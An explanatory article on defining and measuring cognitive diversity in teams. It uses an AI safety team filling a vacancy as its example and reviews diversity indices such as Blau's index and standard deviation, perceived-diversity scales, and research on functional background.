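# Measuring and hiring for cognitive diversity separately from demographic diversity

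## What cognitive diversity means and why hiring for it requires a measure

Cognitive diversity is the degree to which the members of a team differ in what they know, how they process information and what they believe. Management researchers took up the idea in the 1990s, mostly to study companies. They usually compared it with demographic diversity, meaning differences in characteristics such as gender, age, ethnicity and nationality. Most demographic differences are surface-level, so colleagues notice them almost at once. Differences in attitudes, values, beliefs and personality are deep-level, and colleagues discover them only as they get to know each other. An employer who wants a team to think in more varied ways will therefore find it hard to see how an applicant would contribute, and the characteristics that are easy to see may reveal little about how the applicant thinks.

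Take an organization that works on AI safety, the research field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. One of its teams has ten posts and nine people. The nine read the same papers and tend to reach the same conclusions, and their manager would like the tenth to be someone who "thinks differently". Four of the applicants look promising:

- a former accident investigator for an aviation regulator, where the nine have only ever been research engineers;
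- an engineer who plans each experiment in detail weeks ahead, where the nine prefer to try something and see;
- an economist, where the nine all studied computer science;
- an engineer with the same degree and career as the nine, who thinks they are worried about the wrong risk.

Each applicant differs from the team in one respect and might match it in every other. Without an agreed measure, interviewers will probably pick whoever seemed most unusual in conversation, and an accent can create that impression as easily as a belief can. Advice to employers often doesn't address this problem. *The Imperative of Cognitive Diversity in Athletic Training Education* (Kutz and Bates, 2024), a commentary for the profession that treats sports injuries, recommends hiring people who bring new perspectives even if they do not "fit" the existing culture, but offers no method for recognizing them. A measure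 would let the manager compare applicants by the same standard and check a year later whether the team had become more varied.

### Four families of definition

The four applicants match four types of definition in the research literature. In an undergraduate psychology thesis, *What is the “Cognitive” in Cognitive Diversity?*, Pandolfo (2017) reviewed the published definitions and found little agreement on what "cognitive" refers to.

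Work history is the easiest indicator of cognitive diversity to observe. Some researchers treat cognitive diversity as the product of team members' personal and professional backgrounds, and infer it from facts on a résumé. The kinds of work a person has done, such as engineering, research, policy or operations, are usually called their functional background.

Cognitive style is a person's habitual way of taking in and organizing information. *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* (Aggarwal et al., 2019) describes styles as relatively permanent and not necessarily connected with intellectual ability, so equally capable team members can differ in style. Psychologists measure style with several rival questionnaires. One sorts people by whether they are adaptive or innovative, another by whether they decide rationally or intuitively, and a third by how much they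 prefer facts, planning or experimentation.

Other researchers use cognitive diversity to mean differences in disciplinary knowledge and skill. Pandolfo describes one study that created the differences by training team members differently, and another that used educational background and grade averages. Grades rank people by how much they know, whereas a field of study indicates what they know about. *Cognitive and Neurodiversity in Groups* (2024), a literature review, separates vertical differences (of level) from horizontal ones (of kind), and argues that vertical differences tend to make groups work worse, while horizontal ones chiefly make them work better. The manager with the vacancy presumably wants a difference of kind, but a measure that includes grades could give the team a higher diversity score for hiring someone weaker.

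The last family defines cognitive diversity by beliefs, values and preferences. For example, researchers have asked executives about their strategic goals, or team members about right and wrong. Some definitions combine several families, which makes their scores hard to interpret. A team of like-minded people from five professions could get the same score as a team of engineers whose views differ widely.

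### How long the difference lasts

Mello and Rentsch (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity in Teams*, reviewed this literature across several disciplines and concluded that the variety of definitions was hindering both theory and the comparison of results. They ordered the definitions by how stable the characteristic is. According to Kutz and Bates's summary, the review contains as many as nine definitions, ordered in four steps. Trait-like characteristics, such as personality preferences, change least. Developmental ones, such as values and worldviews, shift over a lifetime. Acquired ones, such as knowledge and skills, depend on context and change more readily. Exposed ones come from specific training or a specific role and can change with the setting.

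The ordering was meant to organize a literature, but it also matters for filling the vacancy. If the manager hires for a trait-like difference, it will probably still be there in three years, whereas a newcomer hired for a belief may adopt the majority view after six months of working with the nine. For a difference at the exposed end, the organization may not need to hire at all, because it can give an existing member the role or training that produces it.

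Van Knippenberg and Mell observe in *Past, present, and potential future of team diversity research* that work on team diversity has concentrated on fairly stable attributes, and they see connecting it with research on changeable states as a major task still ahead. Opinions about AI risk are presumably closer to states, since the field changes month by month, so findings about stable attributes may apply poorly to them.

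### Scoring the members or asking them how different they feel

Under any of these definitions, researchers measure a team's cognitive diversity in one of two ways. They can measure each member separately and calculate the spread of the scores. Pandolfo did this for cognitive style, using the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of members' scores from their team's average. Or they can ask members how different from one another they think they are and average the answers.

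The best-known scale of perceived diversity comes from *Joint impact of interdependence and group diversity on innovation* (Van der Vegt and Janssen, 2003), a questionnaire study of 343 people in 41 teams at a financial-services organization. Each member rates, from 1 (to a very small extent) to 7 (to a very large extent), how much the people in the group differ in their way of thinking, their knowledge and skills, their view of the world, and their beliefs about what is right and wrong. These four items span several families of definition, so a middling average could mean that a team varies widely in skill and hardly at all in values.

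Teammates may also disagree about how different they are. Pandolfo gave the scale to engineering students in an introductory design course, who worked in project teams of three to six. Only about 7% of the variation in their ratings was between teams, and the rest was between members of the same team. This may be partly because the course assigned students to teams at random, so the teams did not differ much to begin with. Colleagues who have worked together for years might agree more. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a team's average rating as a fact about the team.

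Dong, Peng and colleagues (2021) developed a version for researchers in *The Development and Validation of a Cognitive Diversity Scale*. They objected that the four-item scale had been developed without the standard steps of test construction and that most of its users had studied teams in firms, which apply knowledge more than they develop it. They interviewed eight members and leaders of Chinese academic research teams, drew 156 descriptive statements from the transcripts, and reduced these to 15 using expert judgments and responses from 299 researchers. The 15 statements fell under the same four headings as the original items. Of the instruments described here, theirs covers the work most similar to an AI safety team's, though all its respondents worked in one country's universities and institutes.

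Neither scale can be used to choose the tenth member, because both depend on people who already know one another, and an applicant has not met the team. Pandolfo waited until November to ask students who had met in September, reasoning that earlier answers about differences in values would have been inaccurate. Individual scores do not have this limitation. Suppose the nine current members score between 2.0 and 2.6 on a five-point scale of liking for detailed plans. The manager can work out before making an offer that an applicant at 4.5 would widen the spread and one at 2.3 would not. A perceived-diversity scale is more useful later, for finding out whether the team has noticed any difference.

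### Reading the numbers

Five statistical ideas recur in the evidence on whether any of this works.

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). Most correlations in research on teams are small. If the correlation is 0.3 and scores follow the usual bell curve, a person in the top half on one quantity has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

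A standardized group difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If women average 3.6 on a questionnaire and men 3.5, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the standardized difference is 0.2. A randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. Even when a difference of that size is real, it can be almost useless for guessing how one applicant thinks.

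Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than error. For the four perceived-diversity items, Pandolfo reports a reliability of 0.78 among the students and 0.84 in the original study, so about a fifth of the variation was error. Those figures measure only how consistently one person answers four similar questions. The reliability of the team averages in the student data was 0.21, so although students had fairly definite impressions of their teams, averaging those impressions did not produce dependable team scores. A claim that a diversity scale is "reliable" could refer to either kind of figure, so it is worth checking which one is meant.

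Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users think it captures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. One check is convergent validity, which is whether two measures of the same thing agree. Pandolfo adopted a published rule of thumb that a correlation above 0.70 is good evidence of agreement, while one below 0.50 suggests that researchers should not use the measures interchangeably. The correlations between the three measures of cognitive diversity in the thesis were all far below 0.50.

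A proxy is an easily observed characteristic that stands in for one that is hard to observe. Dong and colleagues accept that education and work experience are convenient proxies, but point out that one or two proxies can cover only part of how people think. If 60% of applicants with a policy background favor strict licensing of AI developers, compared with 40% of engineers, a manager who hires from the policy group to get a supporter of licensing will succeed 60% of the time. Asking applicants for their views on licensing would work better, provided that they answer honestly.

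### Who works in the field now

How much variety an AI safety team has depends partly on the pool it hires from. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) give a broad but imperfect picture of that pool in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The three work at AE Studio, a technology company that also does research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In spring 2024 they posted an online form on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers read, and promised to donate $40 to AI safety organizations for each eligible response. About 125 people answered questions about their background, personality, moral values and opinions about the field.

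Of these respondents, 84% were male, and most were under 30. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. More than 55% agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. Men and women differed in some of their views on the aims of alignment research. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also covers about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has close ties to AI safety. That group was older than the alignment researchers, with most members over 30, and politically somewhat more uniform, with about 80% progressive.

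The survey's sample was not random. Recruiting through one forum favors people who spend time there, and only about 40% of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so newcomers probably make up a large share of the sample. The field has also grown, from the equivalent of about 300 full-time technical AI safety workers in 2022 to roughly 600 in 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). In its response to the survey, MATS, a research fellowship through which many people enter the field, cited its own data suggesting a large recent change in the gender ratio of entrants. Later figures from the fellowship are consistent with that. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, part of *MATS fellow selection* (2026), analyzes five intakes. For the last intake before summer 2026, it lists 205 women among 700 applicants and 21 among the 68 people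 accepted, about 30% in both cases, though this is only one fellowship.

If the manager's nine researchers were drawn at random from the survey's respondents, the team would have seven or eight men and about a one-in-four chance of including at least one conservative. Those numbers describe gender and broad political leaning, but not how the nine differ in work history, style, training or views on AI.

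The survey suggests that this last point may not be common knowledge within the team. Berg and colleagues asked respondents for their own opinions and for their guesses about what the alignment community believed. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, within five years, but they thought others in the community did. They also underestimated how many others wanted a more multidisciplinary field. Guessing the views of a whole community is harder than guessing those of eight teammates, but a manager who wants a tenth member who disagrees with the other nine would still do well to ask those nine for their views before hiring.

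## Turning individual differences into a team score

Suppose the manager has privately asked each of the nine researchers to rate their agreement that governments should license AI developers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). To find out whether an applicant would make the team more diverse, the manager has to combine the nine answers into one score. Several formulas can do this, but two formulas can rank the same teams in opposite orders because they are based on different ideas of what the most diverse possible team looks like.

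Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, sorted these ideas into three types. They pointed out that the usual definitions specify minimum diversity (everyone on the team is the same) but leave maximum diversity undefined. Later researchers who study how to measure diversity have largely adopted their terms, even where they disagree with the paper.

### Separation, variety and disparity

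Harrison and Klein imagine three research teams, each with eight members, studying how patients experience hospital treatment.

In Team S, half the members revere descriptive, interpretive research and the other half disparage it. Harrison and Klein call this kind of difference "separation", meaning the distance between members' positions on a single scale. It is greatest when a team splits into two equal groups at opposite ends. Since people tend to like and trust those who resemble them, theories of separation predict more conflict, more distrust and worse performance as it grows. In these theories, it usually doesn't matter which end of the scale members share, so a team of eight admirers of interpretive research should get on as well as a team of eight skeptics.

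Team V consists of a psychologist, a human factors engineer, an economist, a sociologist, an anthropologist, a linguist, a hospital administrator and a physician. It has as much variety as eight people can have, because each member is in a different category and no category ranks above another. Harrison and Klein predict that such a team will be more creative and make better decisions, since its members can draw on more information. They also suspect that it is unlikely to form factions, as nobody has an ally from the same discipline. A lone psychologist among seven physicians, or an accident investigator who joined nine research engineers, would be the only member without a colleague from the same discipline.

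Team D has one renowned professor and seven novices, so its members differ in prestige. Harrison and Klein use "disparity" to mean inequality in something people want more of, such as prestige. (In the Rao–Stirling index, the word means the distance between categories, as *Measuring Diversity of Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (2020) explains.) Disparity is greatest when one member has everything and the rest have nothing. The expected results are competition, resentment and junior members who keep quiet.

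These are all predictions from theory, drawn mostly from research on companies, and the hospital teams are invented. But Harrison and Klein's ideas about combining types of diversity seem relevant to research groups. They expect that if one team had the features of both Team V and Team D, the junior specialists would often defer to the professor, and the team would lose much of the benefit of its variety. An AI safety team with a famous leader and nine recent graduates could have this problem however many disciplines the graduates come from. Harrison and Klein also think that a little separation may help, because people who agree about everything may assume that they also know the same things, and so never learn what their colleagues know.

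### The formulas

Harrison and Klein recommend two indices for each type. In the table, *p* is the share of the team in a category, *K* is the number of categories and *n* is the number of members.

| Type | Index | Calculation | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the team's mean | Half the length of the scale: 3 on a 1–7 scale |
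| Separation | Mean Euclidean distance | Each member's root-mean-square distance from the team's members, averaged over the team | Length of the scale ÷ √2: 4.24 on a 1–7 scale |
| Variety | Blau's index | 1 − Σ*p*² | 1 − 1/*K*: 0.875 for eight categories |
| Variety | Teachman's index (entropy) | −Σ*p* ln *p* | ln *K*: 2.08 for eight categories |
| Disparity | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | √(*n* − 1): 2.65 for eight members |
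| Disparity | Gini coefficient | Average difference between members ÷ twice the mean | 1 − 1/*n*: 0.875 for eight members |

Blau's index is the chance that two names drawn at random from a team, with the first put back before the second is drawn, belong to people in different categories.

The disparity indices divide by the mean because inequality is greater when one member has most of a resource than when one member lacks what the others have. If the professor in Team D has published ten papers and the seven novices none, the coefficient of variation is 2.65. If seven members had ten papers each and one had none, it would be 0.38. The standard deviation and Blau's index would be the same in both cases.

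This division makes sense only if the scale has a real zero, as a count of papers does. If six people's answers on licensing are 1, 1, 1, 7, 7 and 7, their coefficient of variation is 0.75. Numbering the same seven boxes from 0 to 6 would raise it to 1.00 without changing anyone's opinion. Harrison and Klein cite a review that found the coefficient of variation to be the most widely used diversity index. Researchers often applied it to disagreement or to variety, so some of their conclusions may be wrong.

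### Two teams and a seventh member

Suppose those six people are Team A, and Team B's answers are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. Both teams have a mean of 4. Team A has a standard deviation of 3.00, the highest possible, and Team B has 2.16. If each point on the scale is a category, Team A has a Blau index of 0.50 and Team B has 0.83. Both calculations are correct, but Team A is more diverse by standard deviation and Team B is more diverse by the Blau index.

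Now let each team hire a seventh member.

| New member's answer | Team A: standard deviation | Team A: Blau | Team B: standard deviation | Team B: Blau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no hire) | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.16 | 0.83 |
| 1 or 7 | 2.97 | 0.49 | 2.26 | 0.82 |
| 2 or 6 | 2.86 | 0.61 | 2.12 | 0.82 |
| 3 or 5 | 2.80 | 0.61 | 2.03 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 2.00 | 0.86 |

To get the highest standard deviation, both teams should hire at the extremes, and the applicant who answers 4 is the worst choice. That applicant is the best choice for Team B if the goal is the highest Blau's index, while Team A would do equally well on that index with anyone who is not at an extreme.

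Which index to use depends on why the manager wants diversity. If they want someone who will argue against the prevailing view, standard deviation is the index to use, because it measures the distance between members' positions. A newcomer to a team of *n* raises the standard deviation only if they are more than √(1 + 1/*n*) standard deviations from the current members' average. For a tenth person joining nine, the threshold is about 1.05 standard deviations. If the nine nearly agree, their standard deviation is small, so almost any dissenter will exceed the threshold. If the manager instead wants to hear positions that nobody on the team holds, variety is the better guide.

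Blau's index is awkward for opinions because it ignores how far apart the answers are. A team that answers 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 gets 0.50, the same as Team A, even though all six members oppose licensing. The result also depends on where the categories begin and end. Harrison and Klein raise this problem for political ideology, asking where the line is between conservative and very conservative. If the manager groups answers of 1 to 3 as opposition and 5 to 7 as support, Team B has three opponents and three supporters, and its index falls to 0.50, the same as Team A's.

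The mismatch between aims and formulas seems to be common. *Let's Fix Diversity Measurement for Continuous Variables* reviews 95 papers relating a team's diversity in age or tenure to its performance. Most of their hypotheses appear to concern variety, while most of their measures capture separation. The review proposes a Coverage and Evenness Index, which measures variety on a continuous scale without first dividing the scale into categories. It classifies the coefficient of variation as a measure of separation, whereas Harrison and Klein classify it as a measure of disparity. The classification makes little practical difference if the teams have similar averages, because the coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean and so ranks those teams in almost the same order as the standard deviation does.

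Asking members how different they feel has the same problem. On Van der Vegt and Janssen's perceived-diversity scale, members rate how much they differ, and people in Team A and Team B could reasonably give the same answer. Harrison and Klein suggest wording the answer options to fit the type of diversity. The top option would describe a team with half its members strongly on each side for separation, and a team in which everyone has a unique background for variety.

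### Spread that comes from measurement error

People misread questions, or would answer differently on another day. These errors make individual scores differ even among people who think alike, so a team's measured diversity will usually be higher than its actual diversity.

The size of the effect can be calculated from the measure's reliability. On a standardized scale, scores in the wider population have a standard deviation of 1, and so a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. If the reliability is 0.80, error accounts for 0.20 of that variance, which gives the error a standard deviation of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.20). A team with no real differences will therefore show a spread of about 0.45, nearly half that of a random selection of people.

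In principle the manager can subtract the error. An observed spread of 0.60 has a variance of 0.36, and subtracting the error variance of 0.20 leaves 0.16, for a real spread of 0.40. But in a small team, chance strongly affects the observed spread. If errors follow a bell curve, nine people with identical views will show a spread between about 0.26 and 0.62 90% of the time, so a manager who observes 0.60 can't rule out that all nine think the same. Doubling the number of comparable questions raises reliability from 0.80 to about 0.89 and reduces the false spread from 0.45 to 0.33. It also reduces the error in comparing one applicant with another.

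Error can distort Blau's index even more. For example, all nine researchers might have a true opinion of 4 on licensing, but each might have a 60% chance of ticking 4, a 20% chance of ticking 3 and a 20% chance of ticking 5. (That matches a reliability of 0.80 if answers in the population have a standard deviation of about 1.4.) Their standard deviation will be low, around 0.6, but their Blau index will average 0.50, which would make them look as diverse as Team A even though they share one opinion.

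Dawson (2011) notes in the doctoral thesis *Measurement of work group diversity* that the standard deviation exaggerates error more than the average absolute distance from the mean does, because squaring gives extra weight to outlying answers.

### Large and small teams

A team of three people from three professions has a Blau index of 0.67, and a team of nine people from nine professions has 0.89, although both are as varied as their size allows. Biemann and Kearney (2010), in *Size does matter*, used simulated data to show that all six indices in the table above are biased when a study includes teams of different sizes. The bias can mislead researchers about the effects of size as well as those of diversity. For example, if large teams publish more only because they have more people, and also get higher diversity scores because of the formula, diversity will appear to increase publications.

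Biemann and Kearney provide corrected formulas. For Blau's index, they multiply the score by *n*/(*n* − 1), which gives the probability that two different team members picked at random belong to different categories. This raises the score of a three-person team by half and that of a ten-person team by a ninth.

Dawson doubts that researchers should always want this correction. When everyone on a team is in a different category, the raw index is 0.83 for a team of six and 0.875 for a team of eight, while the corrected index is 1 for both. If variety matters because it gives a team more information, the team of eight has more of it, and the correction hides that. The corrected index seems better for testing whether two organizations recruit from equally varied pools, and the raw index for measuring how much a particular team covers. The choice hardly matters for the tenth post, where hiring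 the accident investigator would raise the work history index from 0 to 0.18, or to 0.20 with the correction.

Solanas, Selvam and colleagues show in *Some Common Indexes of Group Diversity* that a team also cannot reach an index's standard maximum if its members cannot divide evenly. Four people cannot spread equally over three categories, so their highest possible Blau index is 0.625 instead of the 0.667 that the standard formula gives. When Team A hired a seventh member at one extreme, its standard deviation fell from 3.00 to 2.97, but 2.97 is the most that seven people can reach on this scale because they cannot split into two equal groups. Solanas and colleagues suggest comparing each score with the highest value the team could attain, and on that basis Team A has lost none of its separation.

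### Dawson's objections to the typology

Dawson welcomes the three types as a first step and keeps the definition of disparity almost unchanged, but argues that Harrison and Klein tied separation and variety too closely to particular kinds of data. They define separation for positions on a scale and variety for categories. Yet categories such as nationality or ethnicity often divide people into camps, and differences of degree, such as those in values, can lead a team to examine a problem more carefully.

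Dawson cites a model by van Knippenberg and colleagues in which the same diversity gives a team more information to work with and, under some conditions, also splits it into "us" and "them". An economist who joins nine computer scientists brings knowledge of economics, but may also become "the economist" whose objections the others discount. If so, the manager can't know in advance which type of diversity the hire will add.

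Variety covers two ideas, which Dawson calls range and spread. On a seven-point scale, answers of 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 have a greater range but a smaller spread than answers of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. A team of two engineers, two accountants and two salespeople has a Blau index of 0.67, and so does a team of three engineers, an accountant, a salesperson and a lawyer, even though the second team has one more profession. A manager who mainly wants to know whether the team lacks some kind of expertise may find counting the professions more useful than Blau's index.

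Dawson's last complaint is that Harrison and Klein offer two indices per type with little advice on choosing between them. For separation, Dawson would use the average difference between pairs of members, because separation is about how members differ from one another, while the standard deviation compares each member with the team's average. The pairwise difference is also easier to explain. Two people from Team A differ by 3.6 points on average, and two from Team B by 2.9. For variety, Teachman's index gives more weight to a small minority than Blau's does. A team of nine research engineers and one accident investigator scores 36% of the maximum for two categories on Blau's index and 47% on Teachman's.

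Dawson tested how much the choice of index matters by simulating teams of 3 to 20 members in which one type of diversity had a known correlation with an outcome, then measuring that diversity with matching and mismatched indices. When the true correlation with disparity was 0.30, using the standard deviation gave an average correlation of only 0.11 for data with a real zero. When the outcome depended on spread in Dawson's sense, separation indices shrank the correlation by 20–40% on ordered scales, and disparity indices shrank it more. Only a few substitutions did little harm. The standard deviation measured separation almost as well as the pairwise difference, and Blau's and Teachman's indices were nearly interchangeable.

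The thesis also tested 239 relationships in eight datasets on real teams, including healthcare teams, top management teams and student groups. Many of the average effects were close to zero whichever index Dawson used, so a better formula will not necessarily uncover a strong effect. In studies of many teams like these, a poor index mostly weakens a correlation. The choice of index matters more to a manager filling one vacancy, because it can change which applicant ranks first.

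### One demographic characteristic, three types

Although age is a number, Harrison and Klein argue that age diversity can be separation, variety or disparity, depending on what age means to the people in the team. On a committee that advises a company on retirement benefits, older and younger members may want opposite policies, so age diversity is separation. Among software engineers repairing an old system, the older ones may know the old programming methods and the younger ones the new, so it is variety. In an orchestra or a police squad, colleagues may respect older members for their experience, so it is disparity.

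Researchers likewise treat gender as separation when they assume men and women hold opposing beliefs about how a team should work, as variety when they assume men and women know different things, and as disparity when they study differences in power. *Age and tenure diversity on the work floor*, a field experiment with production teams, attributes some of the inconsistent results about age diversity to researchers using the three meanings as synonyms.

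Suppose the accident investigator is 55 and the nine researchers are all under 30. The age gap could come with a different view of how fast AI should advance, knowledge of how another industry learned from its disasters, or an authority that makes the younger members reluctant to disagree. A score calculated from the ten ages would not show which of these differences, if any, the team has.

Adding several characteristics together makes the score even harder to interpret. Harrison and Klein give the example of a combined index for race and gender in eight-person teams. A team of six White men and two African-American women gets the same total as a team of six African-American women and two White men, or a team of four White men, two White women and two African-American men. Harrison and Klein advise against such totals unless there is a clear theoretical reason for them and evidence that the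 parts belong together.

Harrison and Klein recommend that researchers who want to use a characteristic such as age first check whether people of different ages within each team hold different beliefs, know different things or have different status. If they differ in none of these ways, Harrison and Klein think age diversity is very unlikely to have the effects that theories predict for the team.

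## Functional background as a measure

The former accident investigator's résumé shows their work history, but it is harder to establish whether that history brings a different way of thinking. Researchers who study company executives have inferred differences in thinking from work history since the 1980s, and a few have tested that inference.

### Careers as a substitute for minds

In *Upper Echelons*, Hambrick and Mason (1984) proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategic choices and performance, an idea that became known as upper echelons theory. According to the encyclopedia entry *Upper Echelons Theory*, executives view situations through "highly personalized lenses" formed by their experiences, values and personalities. If an executive from finance pays most attention to costs and one from marketing to customers, the two will make different decisions about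 the same company.

The theory gave researchers a convenient method. Few executives will take a psychological test, but many have published biographies, so a researcher can count how many members of a top team come from finance, marketing or engineering and treat the result as a measure of how differently they think. Bunderson and Van der Vegt (2018), in *Diversity and Inequality in Management Teams*, reviewed three decades of this work in leading journals and found 27 studies of functional diversity, more than of any other kind of difference. Results on whether diverse top teams ran more successful companies were often contradictory.

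### Four ways to score a work history

Part of the confusion comes from how functional diversity is measured. In *Comparing Alternative Conceptualizations of Functional Diversity in Management Teams*, Bunderson and Sutcliffe (2002) pointed out that researchers were using the term for several different things, and distinguished four. The table applies them to two invented teams of four, the specialists and the all-rounders. Each specialist has spent a whole career in a different function: engineering, research, policy or operations. Each all-rounder has spent 40% of their career in engineering and 20% in each of the other three. In both teams, each member now works in a different one of the four functions.

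| Measure | What it compares | Specialists | All-rounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-function diversity | The function in which each member has spent most of their career | 1.00 | 0 |
| Functional background diversity | Members' complete work histories | Highest possible | None |
| Functional assignment diversity | The jobs members do now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intrapersonal functional diversity | The breadth of each member's own history, averaged over the team | 0 | 0.96 |

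To measure dominant-function diversity, the researcher assigns each team member to one function, calculates Blau's index for the team, and divides it by the highest value possible with that number of functions, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Intrapersonal diversity applies the same formula to each person, using shares of a career instead of shares of a team. For an all-rounder who has spent 40% of their career in one function and 20% in each of three others, the squared shares add up to 0.28 (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²). Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.72, and dividing by 0.75, the maximum for four functions, gives 0.96. The team's intrapersonal score is the average of its members' scores.

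Bunderson and Sutcliffe tested the first and last of these measures on teams that managed business units. Teams with more dominant-function diversity shared less information and their units performed worse, while teams whose members had broader careers shared more information and their units performed better. This is likely because people who have worked in several functions know what their colleagues in those functions need to hear, while lifelong specialists may not. Two researchers studying the same teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "functional diversity" if they used different measures.

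The managers in that study were mostly specialists. *Role of Diversity in Team Performance* (Kiss, 2026) reports their average breadth as 0.28. On a list of nine functions, someone who has spent 85% of a career in one function and 15% in another would score about the same. Kiss contrasts this with a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues, in which average breadth was 0.58 and both kinds of diversity were associated with better company performance. Perhaps having different specialties does less harm when everyone also knows something of the others' work, but the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

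Kiss also shows that a team made up half of pure specialists and half of complete generalists can have the same average breadth score as a team in which everyone is moderately broad. In Kiss's computer simulation, ten artificial "managers" worked on tasks that each required several functions. When the managers worked independently, they finished every task only if the team included generalists. Kiss concludes that a third score is needed alongside the other two, to measure the expertise available to the team as a whole. The simulation is weaker evidence about communication, because Kiss programmed the managers to pass tasks only to others with similar skills.

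Hiring the accident investigator would add dominant-function diversity, which was associated with less information sharing in Bunderson and Sutcliffe's data. An investigator who had also spent several years as an engineer would add breadth as well, and might find it easier to explain an aviation regulator's methods to the nine. Business units are much larger than research teams, but people in both probably find it hard to explain their work to those who have never done it.

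### Does the job shape the thinking?

All of these scores are proxies, and they are useful as measures of cognitive diversity only if work experience affects how people think. The classic evidence is an experiment Dearborn and Simon published in 1958. The book chapter *I'll See It When I Believe It* describes how 23 middle managers read a long case about a steel company and named the problem a new president should deal with first. Of the six sales managers, 83% chose sales, compared with 29% of the others.

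Those percentages correspond to five of the six sales managers and five of the other 17. If department made no difference, a gap at least that large in the sales managers' favor would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so department probably did matter. But half of the ten people who chose sales worked in other departments, so a company would not have needed a sales manager to have someone raise the sales problem.

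The managers were also still working in their departments, so the result may reflect their current jobs more than their careers. Jonaityte and Warglien cite the experiment in *Attention and Organizations* as an example of how the division of labor directs attention, with the tasks an organization gives people determining what they notice. If that is the main cause, an accident investigator who takes a job as a research engineer could gradually start noticing what research engineers notice.

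Thirty years later, Walsh (1988) ran a fuller test in *Selectivity and Selective Perception*. Walsh recorded managers' entire work histories and separately measured their belief structures (how they organized their ideas). Walsh then gave them a decision problem with no clear structure and used three indexes to measure how they processed the information. The managers' thinking was less limited than Dearborn and Simon's result had led researchers to expect.

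Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, systematically repeated both studies to find out why they disagreed. The instructions seem to explain the disagreement, because managers saw a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to identify more. Beyer and colleagues also tested the theory that experience shapes perception by shaping beliefs, and found that belief structure did not explain the link. Where experience in a function did have an effect, it mostly made managers less likely to perceive certain problems, which Beyer and colleagues call "selective imperception".

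If the manager asks the nine researchers for the single most serious risk from AI, they may give much the same answer and appear to need an outsider. Asking each of them for ten risks takes little time and might show that they already see more than they usually mention. A career in accident investigation is also weak evidence of what an applicant believes about AI, since even among business managers the effect of experience did not come through beliefs. The effect of experience on attention could be smaller in AI safety too, because a research engineer's work has more in common with a research scientist's than steel sales has with accounting.

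*Top Management Team Heterogeneity* draws on eight years of fieldwork with top teams at a global financial services corporation to compare functional background and three other common proxies with cognitive diversity. Some proxies matched it more closely than others, but differences in power confounded all of them. A team's score weights each member equally, even though its decisions may depend mostly on one or two people.

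### Functional background and types of outcome

Even an imperfect proxy could be useful if teams that score higher on it do better work. Bell and colleagues (2011) combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis. *Composition considerations for fluid teams* (Driskell, Funke and colleagues, 2024) tabulates the resulting estimates, and those for functional background are below. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

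| Outcome or type of team | Estimated correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes, all teams | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Efficiency | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| General performance | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| Design and cross-functional teams | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Top management teams | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| Other and mixed teams | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

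The correlation with creativity is the largest and the most relevant to research, but at 0.18 it is still small. It means that a team in the top half for functional variety has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for creativity, and the interval is wide enough to include a negligible effect. The correlation varies similarly by type of team. Functional variety seems to help teams set up to combine different functions, but to have no effect on average in the miscellaneous group at the bottom of the table. An AI safety team that builds and tests a monitoring system resembles a design team, but one whose members each write their own papers may not.

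Some of the apparent benefit of functional diversity may come from raters' perceptions. In the meta-analysis *Defying conventional wisdom*, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) found that functional diversity had a correlation of 0.12 with performance when people rated performance subjectively, and 0.06 when it was measured objectively.

In *The Effect of Functional Diversity on Team Creativity*, Chen, Presslee and Yang (2025) came closer to the scale of a small research group, with an experiment on 40 pairs of business and engineering students. Functional diversity made the pairs' proposals more unusual but less useful, and had no overall effect on creativity. The students had different fields of study but hardly any work experience, so the experiment is at least as much about training as about work history. Still, an AI safety team that hires an outsider for original ideas should probably expect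 to spend some time working out which ideas are practical.

### Coding an AI safety team

Sales, production and accounting are poor categories for an AI safety team, so the manager needs others. MATS, the research fellowship, has proposed one set. Its staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and other experts in early 2024. In the resulting report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a username) describe three types of researcher:

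- Connectors link theory with experiments, and choose what to test on the basis of their own ideas about the problem.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research, but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

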